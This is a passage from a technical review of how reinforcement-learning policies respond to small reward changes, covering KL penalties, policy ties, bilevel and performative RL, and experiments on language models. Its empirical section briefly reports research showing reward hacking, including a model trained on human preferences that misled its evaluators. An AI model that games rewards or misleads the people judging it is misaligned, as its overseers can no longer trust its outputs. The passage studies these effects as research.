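In the recent work cited here, KL coefficients range from 0 to 0.04. Much of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) trains models with coefficients of 0 and 0.04, and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compares 0 with 0.005. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as commonly used. *iGRPO* (2026) tries values from 0 to 0.001 and scores best at 0.0001, though the scores differ little. *DeepTool* (2026) sets the coefficient to 0. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) uses no reference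 model, and according to *BFS-PO* (2026), the objective of DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, has no KL penalty.

The movement bound is uninformative once it reaches 1, the largest possible distance. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single grading error changes the reward by 1, so the bound is informative only if β is above 0.5. Every coefficient in the table is at least twelve times smaller than that. GRPO also usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses. For right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the reward relative to the penalty.

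The policy may move only a little even when the bound is useless. Suppose the reference answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and a faulty grader starts to accept a particular wrong answer that the reference gives 0.1% of the time. With a small β, the optimum gives only accepted answers, in the reference's proportions, so the wrong answer gets a probability of 0.001/0.301, or about 0.3%. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that if the reference never answers a question correctly, the optimum is the reference itself, because there is no reward to gain. Once the grader accepts the wrong answer to such a question, nearly all the probability moves to it. The reference thus protects the policy mainly on questions that the model could already answer.

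The coefficient reported in a paper may also overstate the penalty. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that one way to estimate the penalty's gradient doesn't enforce the penalty at all. GX-Chen and colleagues mention that GRPO may in effect penalize the divergence of the reference from the policy, instead of the reverse, which would change the optimum. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference, with β = 0.001 and a reward difference of 0.1, the odds would be about 200 to 1 instead of 10⁴³ to 1. But when the two rewards are nearly equal, the probabilities change just as steeply with the reward difference under either penalty.

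Even a small penalty can affect training. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, a penalty coefficient of 0.005 moderately slows how fast responses shorten when the reward is the model's own certainty. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that without its penalty, GRPO's error rose during training on tasks with rare rewards, although that penalty kept the policy close to a recent copy of itself instead of a fixed reference. These experiments measure scores, response lengths and the variety of responses, but not how far the policy moves when the reward changes.

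### When the model can't represent the optimum

The uniqueness proof assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. A real model can produce only some distributions, so more than one policy can still be optimal despite the penalty.

A small example from *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) can show how the optimum can be unstable even with KL regularization. A model writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and gets a reward of 1 if the first and last tokens match. Its choice of last token can depend only on the middle one. Suppose the reference makes all 27 sequences equally likely and β = 0.1. An optimal policy then picks one token for each middle token and nearly always puts it on both sides. Any pick is equally good, so with three choices for each of three middle tokens, 27 policies tie for the regularized optimum. A tiny bonus for starting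 with 0 leaves only one of them optimal, and the policy that favors 1 on both sides of every middle token is at a distance of almost 1 from it. If the last token could also depend on the first, the optimum would be unique, and a bonus of e would move it by at most 5e.

Dymetman trained such a model from a slightly uneven reference. As β fell from 0.2 to 0.01, the probability of the most likely sequence, 0-0-0, rose from 63% to 99.6%. He attributes this collapse mainly to the model's limited memory, though he finds that a model with full memory also collapses when β is small. But a model that picks a random first token and copies it twice is also always correct and stays closer to the reference, so the final policy can't be the best one available, and training must have got stuck.

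### Which optimal policy survives at zero temperature?

Müller and Cayci prove that, in a finite MDP, the regularized optimum approaches the optimal policy closest to the reference as the temperature goes to zero. They measure closeness by the KL divergence in each state, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. For right-or-wrong rewards, Dymetman shows that the limit is the reference restricted to correct answers. If the reference gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the limit.

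With an entropy bonus, the reference is the policy that chooses all actions equally often. The limit need not split the probability equally among tied actions, however, because entropy in later states counts too. Suppose room A has two buttons that do exactly the same thing, and the agent has to press one of them at every step. At x = 0, choosing A now brings an entropy of log 2 at each later step, which is worth 9τ log 2 at the start. The odds of A over B are therefore

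exp(9τ log 2/τ) = 2⁹ = 512

at every temperature. In the limit the agent still chooses A with probability 0.998, although both rooms pay the same and the second button is useless. In a numerical example with three states, Jhaveri and colleagues similarly find that the learned policy settles on one of two equally good actions.

Their remedy is to compute Q at a low temperature, such as τ², and then apply softmax at the higher temperature τ. In the button example, the odds of choosing A become 2 to the power 9τ, which approaches 1 as τ falls. At τ = 0.01, the agent chooses A with probability 0.516. In finite problems with an entropy bonus, this method leads to an equal split among the best actions in every state.

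Either limit still selects among optimal policies, so it jumps at ties like any other selection rule. For a fixed positive τ, the policy is continuous in the reward, but its slope grows without bound as τ approaches zero.

Training can have the same effect as a penalty even when β is 0. Müller and Cayci study the natural policy gradient, which measures step size by the change in action probabilities rather than in parameters. With infinitely small steps and a policy stored as a table, training for a time t produces exactly the regularized optimum with temperature 1/t and the initial policy as its reference. If each response is a single action, a reward change of e can then move the policy by at most et/2. Neural networks trained in finite steps only resemble this ideal case, but the result suggests that a short run without a KL term may be more stable than one would expect from β = 0.

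### Breaking ties on purpose

If several policies are tied for optimal, designers who know which one they want can add a small reward bonus h to its actions. This creates a gap of at least h between the chosen action and the alternatives in every state, so no reward change smaller than (1 − γ)h/2 can change the optimal policy. At γ = 0.9, a bonus slightly above 0.02 protects against reward errors of 0.001. The bonus sacrifices no return under the original reward, because the chosen policy was already optimal. Entropy regularization still lets the policy change somewhat, and it also reduces return.

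However, the bonus only moves the point where the optimal policy switches. In the two-room problem, a bonus of 0.02 for choosing A moves the switch from x = 0 to x ≈ 0.0022, where the policy is as fragile as it was at the original tie. A bonus works well if the designers know roughly where the true reward lies and can move the switch away from it.

Xu describes the KL penalty as a tie-breaker that favors the base model's style. GX-Chen and colleagues object that it never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. They adjust the reward of every response above some quality threshold to cancel differences in probability under the reference model, so that the optimal policy gives all these responses the same probability. Noise in the rewards of good responses then has no effect unless it moves a response across the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, the best response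 has a reward of 1, β is 0.001 and the reference model gives all responses the same probability. A response with a reward of 0.79 is almost never produced, while one with a reward of 0.81 is as likely as the best.

### Planning for the worst reward

Another approach is to choose the policy with the best worst-case return over all rewards near the estimated one. If "near" means that no reward differs from its estimate by more than e, this adds no stability. The worst case for every policy is that all rewards are lower by e, which reduces every policy's return by the same amount, so tied policies stay tied.

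The result changes if an adversary who lowers some rewards has to raise others. In one state, let the adversary add c(a) to the value of each action, subject to

Σ π_ref(a) · exp(−c(a)/β) ≤ 1.

The adversary's most harmful choice against a policy p is c(a) = −β log(p(a)/π_ref(a)). It lowers the values of actions that p takes more often than the reference does and raises those it takes less often. This reduces the average value of p by β times its KL divergence from the reference, which is exactly the KL penalty. The adversary can't do more harm because KL divergence is never negative. Maximizing the reward minus a KL penalty is therefore the same as maximizing the worst-case reward over this set. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, apart from a constant.

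In the two-room problem with x = 0.01 and τ = 0.1, the regularized policy chooses B with probability 0.71. The worst change in the set for this policy raises the value of A by 0.055 and lowers that of B by 0.035, so both rooms are worth 9.055 and any mix of them earns that amount. Always choosing B could earn as little as 9.021 under a different change in the set. If the original reward was right, the regularized policy earns 0.026 less than always choosing B.

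*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) established this equivalence for a broad class of regularizers. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2022) extended the idea to disturbances in the dynamics. It showed that maximizing the entropy-regularized objective maximizes a lower bound on a worst-case return.

This kind of robustness concerns the return of a fixed policy when the true reward differs from the estimate. If the designers learn the true reward and retrain, the policy changes, and the original policy's worst-case return does not bound the size of that change.

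## How do methods that tune a reward through the policy it produces handle jumps?

These methods adjust a reward step by step, following the slope of an objective that depends on the optimal policy. This slope doesn't exist where the policy jumps. Most published methods avoid this problem by assuming that troublesome ties don't occur or by adding regularization, while one averages over random training runs. Jumps are more serious when a policy changes the problem it was trained on, because retraining may then never converge.

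### Fitting a reward model to its own policy

In bilevel reinforcement learning, the outer problem chooses a reward or environment parameter by evaluating the policy that is optimal under it. The inner problem finds that policy by ordinary reinforcement learning with the parameter fixed.

One example is learning a reward from human preferences. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure as a loop that trains a policy on the current reward model, asks people to compare pairs of the policy's trajectories (records of the states and actions in a run), and refits the reward model to their answers. The refitting step treats the trajectories as fixed data, even though a different reward model would have produced a different policy, and so different trajectories for people to compare.

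PARL includes this dependence in the objective. Let x stand for the parameters of the reward model and π_x for the policy that is optimal under it. If the model assigns total rewards R₁ and R₂ to two trajectories, it predicts that a person prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)). The loss ℓ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. The outer objective F(x) is the average loss over pairs of trajectories from π_x, and its gradient is

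∇F(x) = E[∇ℓ] + E[ℓ · Σ ∇ log π_x(a | s)],

where all gradients are with respect to x and the sum runs over every step of both trajectories. The first term is the usual one for fitting a model to fixed data. The second accounts for the change in the trajectories, and it needs the derivative of the optimal policy with respect to the reward.

In the two-room problem, suppose random events that people care about happen in both rooms but don't change either room's average reward. The reward model predicts people's choices fairly well for pairs of runs in room A, with an average loss of 0.3, but no better than chance in room B, where the loss is 0.69. While x is negative, the optimal policy always chooses room A, so the outer objective is 0.3. The objective jumps to 0.69 as soon as x is positive, because the optimal policy then always chooses room B.

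On either side of the tie, a small change in x doesn't change the policy, so the second term of the gradient is zero. At the tie, the derivative doesn't exist. The same holds in any finite MDP where a policy can assign any available action to each state. The usual procedure, which omits the second term, therefore computes the right gradient for almost every reward, but the gradient doesn't reveal the jump with or without that term.

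### Assuming that the optimum is unique

PARL computes the missing derivative by implicit differentiation. Let J(x, w) be the return of the policy with parameters w under the reward x, and let w* be the best w. The slope of J in w is zero at w* for every x. Differentiating that condition gives, when w and x are single numbers,

dw*/dx = −(∂²J/∂w∂x)/(∂²J/∂w²).

With many parameters, the denominator becomes the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, and the method has to invert it. At the tie in the two-room problem, every policy has the same return, so the denominator is zero.

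Chakraborty and colleagues exclude this case by assuming a PL inequality with a unique optimum and a Hessian whose eigenvalues stay away from zero. They suggest that tables of probabilities or softmax policies meet the uniqueness requirement, but softmax scores are never unique, so the Hessian always has a zero eigenvalue. Fixing one score per state would remove this ambiguity, but without regularization the best remaining scores are usually infinite.

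Under these assumptions, the average squared outer gradient falls in proportion to 1/T, where T counts steps of an outer algorithm that receives exact derivatives, not interactions with an environment. On three simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds and a program in place of human judges, the method needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier preference-learning methods. It also opened the door in a door-opening task where the baseline got stuck. These results are good reasons to account for where the trajectories come from, but the experiments didn't test whether the optimum was unique.

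### Assuming a uniform PL inequality

Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, avoid second derivatives by training two policies. One maximizes the return J. The other maximizes J − σG, where G is the outer loss and σ is a small positive number, so it gives up a little return to please the designer. The outer gradient is then approximately

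∇G + (∇J at the first policy − ∇J at the second policy)/σ,

with ∇G taken at the second policy and all gradients taken with respect to the reward parameters only.

To ensure that this approximates the true gradient, they assume that the objective J − σG satisfies the PL inequality with one constant for all small σ. As with the objectives f + σh earlier, this forces G to have the same value at all optimal parameters where the gradient of J is zero. The assumption therefore allows such ties only if the designer is indifferent between the tied policies, and those ties cause no trouble.

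The method needs on the order of ε⁻³ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reduce the average squared outer gradient to ε, apart from an error that depends on how well a neural network can represent the action values. Dividing by σ increases the number of samples needed because it magnifies the noise in the two estimates. With σ² close to ε, the method takes about ε⁻¹ outer steps, each requiring about ε⁻² samples.

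### Differentiating a regularized optimum

Entropy regularization removes the need to assume anything about ties, because the optimal policy is a smooth function of the reward. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, differentiate the softmax formula and get

∇π(a | s) = π(a | s) · (∇Q(s, a) − ∇V(s))/τ.

They find ∇V by differentiating the regularized Bellman equation. This gives another Bellman equation for the regularized optimal policy, with the derivative of the reward in place of the reward. So ∇V(s) is the discounted sum of reward derivatives that this policy collects from s onward, and computing it doesn't require a Hessian.

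In the two-room problem, the reward derivative is 1 at each step in room B and 0 elsewhere. Hence ∇Q(B) = 9, ∇Q(A) = 0 and ∇V = 9p at the start, where p is the probability of choosing B. The formula gives

dp/dx = 9p(1 − p)/τ,

which is 2.25/τ at the tie. At τ = 0.01 the slope there is 225, but at x = 0.02 it is only 0.000014. A low temperature squeezes the whole transition into a narrow strip, and outside it the outer objective is nearly flat.

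All these methods guarantee only a small outer gradient, which can occur even when the reward model is poor. At x = 0.02 and τ = 0.01, the gradient is tiny, but the reward model still does no better than chance on almost every pair. Without regularization, the gradient is exactly zero at every x except 0.

Yang and colleagues treat finite states and actions and need about ε⁻³·⁵ samples. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, extend the approach to continuous spaces and parameterized policies, and reduce this to about ε⁻². A network may be unable to represent the softmax policy exactly, so their gradient has an error that depends on the mismatch. Several parameter settings may also be optimal for the same reward. They allow this but assume a "localized selection map", a rule that picks one of the optimal settings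 for each reward, so the problem of selecting among optima remains, now for parameters.

### Deriving the curvature

Gaur and colleagues (2026) keep the two-policy idea but prove that the curvature it needs is present. As described earlier, a strong enough KL penalty gives their neural policy a single best setting in a ball around the reference. The derivative of that setting with respect to the reward is at most L/m, the same ratio that bounds its movement.

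They also reduce the noise by estimating both policies' gradients from the same trajectories, suitably weighted, rather than from separate runs. The two estimates then have nearly equal errors, and the gap between those errors shrinks as the policies get closer. Dividing by a small number no longer magnifies the noise, so about ε⁻² samples are enough. This count includes the data for training the network that estimates action values, provided that a fixed list of features can represent those values exactly.

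They checked the rate in a small continuous-state problem where they could calculate the exact gradient, and the gradient's average square fell with the number of interactions as predicted. On a simulated walking task with five seeds, their method had higher mean returns than an adapted version of the 2025 method. However, the theorem applies to the best policy near the reference at a fixed and possibly large penalty. It doesn't cover what would happen to the outer objective if the designer later weakened the penalty.

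### Judging the policy that training returns

In *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) fix a randomized training algorithm and define the outer objective as the average outer loss of the policy it returns, rather than the loss of an exactly optimal policy. This objective is well defined even when two policies tie, because each run returns one policy and the loss is averaged over runs.

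To make this average differentiable, they add noise to the reward signals. If a reward r lies between −1 and 1, training receives either +2, with probability ½ + r/4, or −2. The average signal is still r. For r = 0.5, the probability of +2 is 0.625, and for r = 0.51 it is 0.6275. Once we know every random outcome in a run, including these signs, the returned policy is fixed, whatever the reward parameters are. The parameters affect only how probable each run is, and those probabilities vary smoothly. The gradient is therefore

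∇F(x) = E[∇G + (G − c) · S],

where S is the sum, over all signals in the run, of the gradients of their log probabilities, and c is any constant that doesn't depend on the run. Nothing in this formula differentiates through the training steps.

A simple training algorithm for the two rooms smooths the jump only on average over runs, because each run still ends in one room or the other. Suppose rewards lie between −2 and 2, so the signals are ±4, and the algorithm draws N signals from each room and picks the room with the higher average. Near x = 0, the probability of choosing B rises with x at a rate of about 0.073√N, which is 7.3 for N = 10,000 and 73 for N = 1,000,000. This probability changes gradually, but more accurate training makes the change steeper, and in the limit of large N the jump returns.

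If training must come within δ of the best return, the method needs about δ⁻⁶ε⁻² interactions. One factor of δ⁻² is the length of a training run. Another arises because the outer objective curves more sharply when runs are longer, and the third because S gets noisier as it sums more signals. When δ = ε, the total is about ε⁻⁸. Saxena and Aggarwal note that this isn't a proven lower bound.

Their setting is also harder than the others because the policy has to satisfy a constraint, such as a safety budget. They assume that some policy always satisfies the constraint by some margin, and that every direction in parameter space changes the policy by at least a fixed amount (Fisher non-degeneracy). Together with their bounds on how fast log probabilities change, Fisher non-degeneracy excludes policies that are nearly deterministic in every state. They allow for a remaining error when the best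 policy lies outside the policy class.

| Work | How it deals with ties | Which policy the outer objective judges | Samples for a squared gradient of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Assumes a unique optimum and an invertible Hessian | The exact optimum | No count; about ε⁻¹ steps with exact derivatives |
| Gaur and colleagues (2025) | Assumes a uniform PL inequality | An exact optimum | ε⁻³ |
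| Yang and colleagues | Entropy regularization, finite problems | The regularized optimum | ε⁻³·⁵ |
| Saxena and colleagues | Entropy regularization and an assumed selection map | A selected regularized optimum | ε⁻² |
| Gaur and colleagues (2026) | Strong KL penalty | The best policy near the reference | ε⁻² |
| Saxena and Aggarwal | Needs no unique optimum | The policy that training returns, averaged over runs | ε⁻⁸ if δ = ε |

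The counts in the last column don't rank the methods, because each refers to the gradient of a different function and leaves out constants that depend on the temperature and the discount factor. An ε⁻² method with a heavy penalty may find a flat point of an objective that the designer cares about less than the objective with the ε⁻⁸ bound.

### Games with very many players

Jumps disrupt the designer's search in bilevel reinforcement learning, whereas in a mean-field game they disrupt the agents themselves. A mean-field game describes a very large number of identical agents whose rewards and dynamics depend on the mean field, which is the distribution of the whole population over the states. In equilibrium, the agents' policy is optimal given the mean field and produces that mean field when everyone follows it.

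The obvious way to find an equilibrium is to guess a mean field, compute an optimal policy for it, compute the mean field that policy produces, and repeat. This converges if each round is a contraction, meaning it brings any two mean fields closer by at least a fixed factor. Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in finite games this almost never holds. If the selection rule always picks from a finite list of policies, as the alphabetical and equal-split rules do, a round either gives the same result for every mean field or is not Lipschitz continuous. This is because mean fields form a connected set, and a continuous map on a connected set can't take only finitely many values unless it is constant. A round that gives different results for different mean fields therefore has to jump.

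In one example, agents choose between left and right and pay a penalty equal to the share of agents on their side. The only equilibrium has half on each side. If 51% go left, the best response is to go right, so everyone does. In the next round everyone goes left, and the population keeps switching sides forever.

With entropy regularization at temperature τ, if a share p goes left in one round, the share going left in the next is 1/(1 + exp((2p − 1)/τ)). At τ = 1, a start of 0.6 leads to 0.45, 0.525 and 0.4875, converging to a half. At τ = 0.1, even a start of 0.51 leads to 0.45, 0.73, 0.01 and then almost 1, and the swings continue. Cui and Koeppl prove in general that a high enough temperature makes each round a contraction, because the softmax policy changes at most in proportion to the change in action values divided by τ. In their left–right test, the theorem guarantees convergence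 above τ = 1, and they observed it from 0.7.

The iteration then finds an equilibrium of the regularized game, which can differ from the original game's equilibrium. Suppose the penalty for crowding is twice as large on the right. The true equilibrium has two thirds of the agents on the left, but at τ = 1 the regularized one has only 57%. An agent who always went left would get 0.12 more reward than the rest. This gain is called exploitability, and it is zero in a true equilibrium.

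The regularized equilibria approach true ones as the temperature falls, but the iteration may not find them at low temperatures. Whether any temperature is high enough for the iteration to converge and low enough for the result to be accurate depends on the game. In a model of an epidemic, the lowest average exploitability with a uniform reference policy was 0.281. Repeatedly replacing the reference with the latest solution reduced it to 0.068. In a game with taxis, no temperature worked, because the policy kept switching between two modes at low temperatures and stayed near a uniform reference at high ones, with an exploitability of about 35.

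These results are for games with a fixed number of steps. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) proves a contraction for long-run average rewards, where small changes in dynamics can otherwise do the most damage. The equilibrium mean field, again that of the regularized game, is then unique, and the iteration converges to it geometrically.

### Environments that respond to the policy

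A single policy can also change its own environment. A recommender system changes what its users like, and self-driving cars change how pedestrians cross the road. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two goals. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about, so retraining in that environment cannot improve it. It is performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more once the environment had changed in response.

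They give an example with one state and two actions, *a* and *b*. If the policy chooses *a* with probability *q*, the reward is ½ − *kq* for *a* and ½ + *kq* for *b*, where *k* is a small positive number. Whenever *q* is above zero, *b* has the higher reward, so the only stable policy is to always choose *b*, which gives a reward of ½. Choosing *a* with probability ¼ would give a higher average reward, ½ + *k*/8.

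At the stable policy, q = 0, both actions yield ½, so retraining settles only if the selection rule breaks the tie in favor of b. With the equal-split rule, q alternates endlessly between 0 and ½, and with the alphabetical rule it alternates between 0 and 1.

The same idea was studied earlier for classifiers and other predictors, under the name *performative prediction*. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that repeated retraining converges if the loss is strongly convex and the data change little enough in response to the model. The threshold is a ratio of the L/m kind. Each retrained solution moves by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the data, so the data must change by less than the inverse of that multiple per unit change in the model. The paper shows that this threshold is tight.

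The return in an MDP is linear in the occupancy measure (the discounted frequency of each state and action), so it has no such curvature. Mandal and colleagues add some by subtracting λ/2 times the sum of squared frequencies. In their one-state example with γ = 0, each round of retraining changes q to ½ − kq/λ, or to 0 if that is negative. With k = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, q converges to ⅓. With λ = 0.05, q alternates between 0 and ½ if it starts at 0. A λ above k restores the contraction but also moves the stable point away from q = 0, which happens to raise the reward in this example.

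For general problems with S states, their theorem requires λ to exceed

12 · S^(3/2) · (2k_r + 5S · k_p)/(1 − γ)⁴,

where k_r and k_p limit how strongly the rewards and the dynamics respond to a change in the occupancy measure. With ten states, γ = 0.9, k_r = 0.01 and fixed dynamics, this is about 76,000. A penalty of that size would swamp any reward between 0 and 1 and leave the policy with little to do except spread its visits evenly. The condition is probably far from necessary. In a grid world where a second agent could override the first one's moves, λ = 1 was enough unless the second agent responded very sharply. With weaker regularization, retraining did fail to converge.

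Mandal and colleagues also show that, for a suitable λ, the resulting policy is nearly stable under the original reward when the environment responds weakly. However, their bound on the shortfall contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is a million at γ = 0.9.

Later work keeps the regularization but relaxes other assumptions. The earlier bound on the number of rounds grows with the number of states, so Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, extend the convergence result to large problems in which a list of features determines the rewards and dynamics. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment respond gradually, depending on its own past as well as the current policy, and requires a similar λ. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025)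 studies convergence to an approximately stable policy when some of the data are corrupted.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for the optimal policy instead of a stable one. In its test problem, with five states and four actions, the reward for each action equals the probability with which the policy chooses it. Under the uniform policy, every action has a reward of ¼ and leads to the same distribution over next states. All four actions are therefore equally good, and because of the entropy bonus, retraining from the uniform policy always returns the uniform policy, although a policy that always took the same action would receive a reward of 1 at every step.

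## Do trained models show these jumps?

So far, no experiment on language models seems to have clearly shown such a jump. Xu reports large shifts in behavior after a slight change to a reward, but he compares single training runs and doesn't measure the change. In a better-controlled experiment on programming tasks, behavior shifted gradually.

### What would count as a jump

To demonstrate a jump, experimenters need to know how large the reward change is, because any model will behave differently if the reward changes enough. They also need to train several models under each reward, since two runs with the same reward rarely end in the same policy. Finally, they need to test more than two rewards, because with only two, a sudden jump looks the same as a gradual change.

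Suppose a model starts out using two answer styles equally often, and both earn the same reward. Experimenters could add a bonus x to one style and train several models at each of ten values of x between −0.01 and 0.01. Without a KL penalty, if training finds exact optima, that style's share of answers will jump from 0% to 100% at x = 0. With a KL penalty of β = 0.001, the optimal share is 1/(1 + exp(−x/β)), which rises from 27% at x = −0.001 to 73% at x = 0.001. If training stops well short of the optimum, the curve will probably be flatter.

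### Xu's experiments

Xu started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. He trained it on safety prompts, human-values prompts and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each kind. He made one pass over the prompts, with eight responses to each and a KL coefficient of 0.001.

Xu trained Model-1 and Model-2 on the same data but slightly modified the safety reward model between the two runs. For Model-3, he kept Model-1's reward models and removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. He tested all three on safety and human-values benchmarks that differed from the training data. He reports widespread shifts in performance between Model-1 and Model-2, and a large difference between Model-1 and Model-3.

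The first comparison is weaker evidence that policies are brittle than Xu claims. He doesn't explain how he modified the safety reward model or how far its scores moved, and even a slight modification can change the scores of some responses a lot. He also reports no repeated runs. He says that two software frameworks gave comparable training curves and final performance, which suggests that the results were roughly reproducible, but he gives no figures.

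The KL penalty also complicates the interpretation because it makes the optimal policy change continuously with the reward. But at Xu's coefficient of 0.001, the movement bound allows a complete change of policy after a reward change of only 0.002. The modified reward model's scores probably moved by more than that, so the shift between Model-1 and Model-2 needn't involve a tie.

The comparison with Model-3 is further from the theory, because removing prompts doesn't change the reward for any response. If training could set the policy separately for each prompt, the best answers to the remaining prompts would stay the same. Xu suggests that the removed prompts influenced how the model balances its three rewards, which is possible because a network uses the same weights for every prompt. But removing prompts normally also changes the order of the remaining ones, which is one effect of a new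 random seed. In a single pass, the 200 prompts would have supplied only about 1,600 responses, so the new order may have mattered as much as the content of the removed prompts.

Xu acknowledges in an appendix that his theory still lacks systematic quantitative validation. He posted the paper in July 2025 and has apparently not revised it, and there seems to be no published replication or detailed critique of the experiments. The website of SafeAGI-01, an AI safety research initiative, lists a 2026 follow-up, *Epistemic Traps*. In it, Xu and his co-authors test six families of models, but with a different theory, which attributes misbehavior to a model's mistaken picture of the world.

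### The studies that Xu reinterprets

Much of Xu's empirical evidence comes from other people's results. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one of these sources, measured how reinforcement learning for reasoning affects instruction-following. The figures below are percentages before and after training. A response counts as following instructions only if it meets every constraint in the prompt.

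| Starting model | Follows all instructions | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 → 9.52 | 1.21 → 14.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 → 10.48 | 13.59 → 28.39 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 → 8.33 | 18.91 → 24.88 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 → 7.85 | 20.68 → 32.61 |

All four models improved at correctness, which the reward measured, but got worse at following instructions, which it didn't measure. A jump between tied policies could produce this pattern, but so could gradual drift, because the updates that improve correctness also change weights that instruction-following depends on. The figures are for models before and after training, not for models trained under two similar rewards, so they can't be used to distinguish the two explanations. Even Qwen2.5-7B, which declined the most, kept about two thirds of its original instruction-following rate, which looks more like gradual drift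 than a jump.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports drift that ties can't easily explain. The paper tracked features of a language model's style, such as sentence structure and formatting, as the model was trained on moral dilemmas with GRPO. Among the features significantly associated with the reward, 82% moved in the rewarded direction. But bullet points became more common even though they were associated with slightly lower rewards. If training had simply switched to another optimal policy, bullet points should have become rarer.

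Xu also cites *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), another comparison of a model before and after training. After the model was trained on human preferences, its performance as judged by human evaluators rose by 9.4 points, while its actual correctness fell by 1.8 points. This shows that the model learned what a flawed reward favored, which can happen with or without ties.

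Xu's example of a jump that designers might want is *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025). Its reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for each token by which the response misses a length stated in the prompt. A response that misses by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, and a correct answer that misses by 3,400 tokens earns less than a wrong answer of the right length. The models learned to match the requested length closely, as one would expect from a substantial penalty.

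An exactly optimal policy would give answers of the requested length, where correct answers of that length exist, even if the penalty were a hundred times smaller. Training with such a penalty would show whether the model still learned to control the length of its answers, but Xu discusses only the value 0.0003.

Some training algorithms, however, amplify tiny rewards. GRPO usually subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If eight responses to a prompt are all correct, they all score 0, and the model learns nothing from them. If four of the eight receive a bonus of 0.001, their scores become 1 and the others' become −1, as if four had been right and four wrong. A bonus of 0.00001 would have nearly the same effect, although implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, which limits the amplification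 for extremely small bonuses. Tiny reward changes can therefore affect behavior within a realistic number of training steps, even if the model is far from an exact optimum. Xu's experiments used this kind of normalization.

### A series of graded rewards

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) come closest to a proper test in *Correctness vs Efficiency*. They trained models to solve programming contest problems, where a program has to be both correct and fast. The reward was 1 if a program passed every test whose input was shorter than a given limit, and 0 otherwise. With a low limit, slow programs could earn the reward because they were never tested on large inputs. Zheng and colleagues used five limits, from 100 to 1,000,000 characters, and a sixth reward that included all tests. In each setting, every run started from the same model and had no KL penalty.

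They then judged all the models on the full set of tests. The table shows how many programs in each setting failed because they ran out of time or memory.

| Inputs counted by the reward | Reasoning only | With a Python tool | With a terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 characters | 153 | 140 | 139 |
| Up to 1,000 | 167 | 139 | 131 |
| Up to 10,000 | 157 | 126 | 114 |
| Up to 100,000 | 158 | 109 | 89 |
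| Up to 1,000,000 | 124 | 99 | 80 |
| All | 104 | 89 | 69 |

In the two settings with tools, the number falls at every step, and no step accounts for more than 36% of the total decline. With reasoning only, it changes irregularly at first and then falls over the last two steps.

Zheng and colleagues also repeated the reasoning-only runs with three random seeds for each of three rewards, using models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For the larger model, 17.3% of attempts at hard problems ran out of time or memory when the limit was 1,000 characters, compared with 8.7% when the reward included all tests. The standard deviations between seeds were 1.3 and 0.9 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be noise. Wrong answers and crashes were less common with the 1,000-character limit (37.5%) than with all tests (49.0%).

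The two groups of models solved almost the same share of problems overall, 61.7% and 61.6%, so they were nearly tied under the strictest reward, although they failed in different ways. Exact optima can jump when policies are nearly tied, but the trained models showed a range of intermediate behavior. Averaging the weights of a loosely trained model and a strictly trained one in varying proportions reproduced this range with almost no change in the success rate, so the two models seem to belong to a continuous family of about equally good policies.

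These results don't rule out jumps after small reward changes, because the stricter limit lowers the reward for some programs from 1 to 0, the largest change possible. The experiment also used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by it amplifies tiny changes, which might make them matter.

### How much identical runs differ

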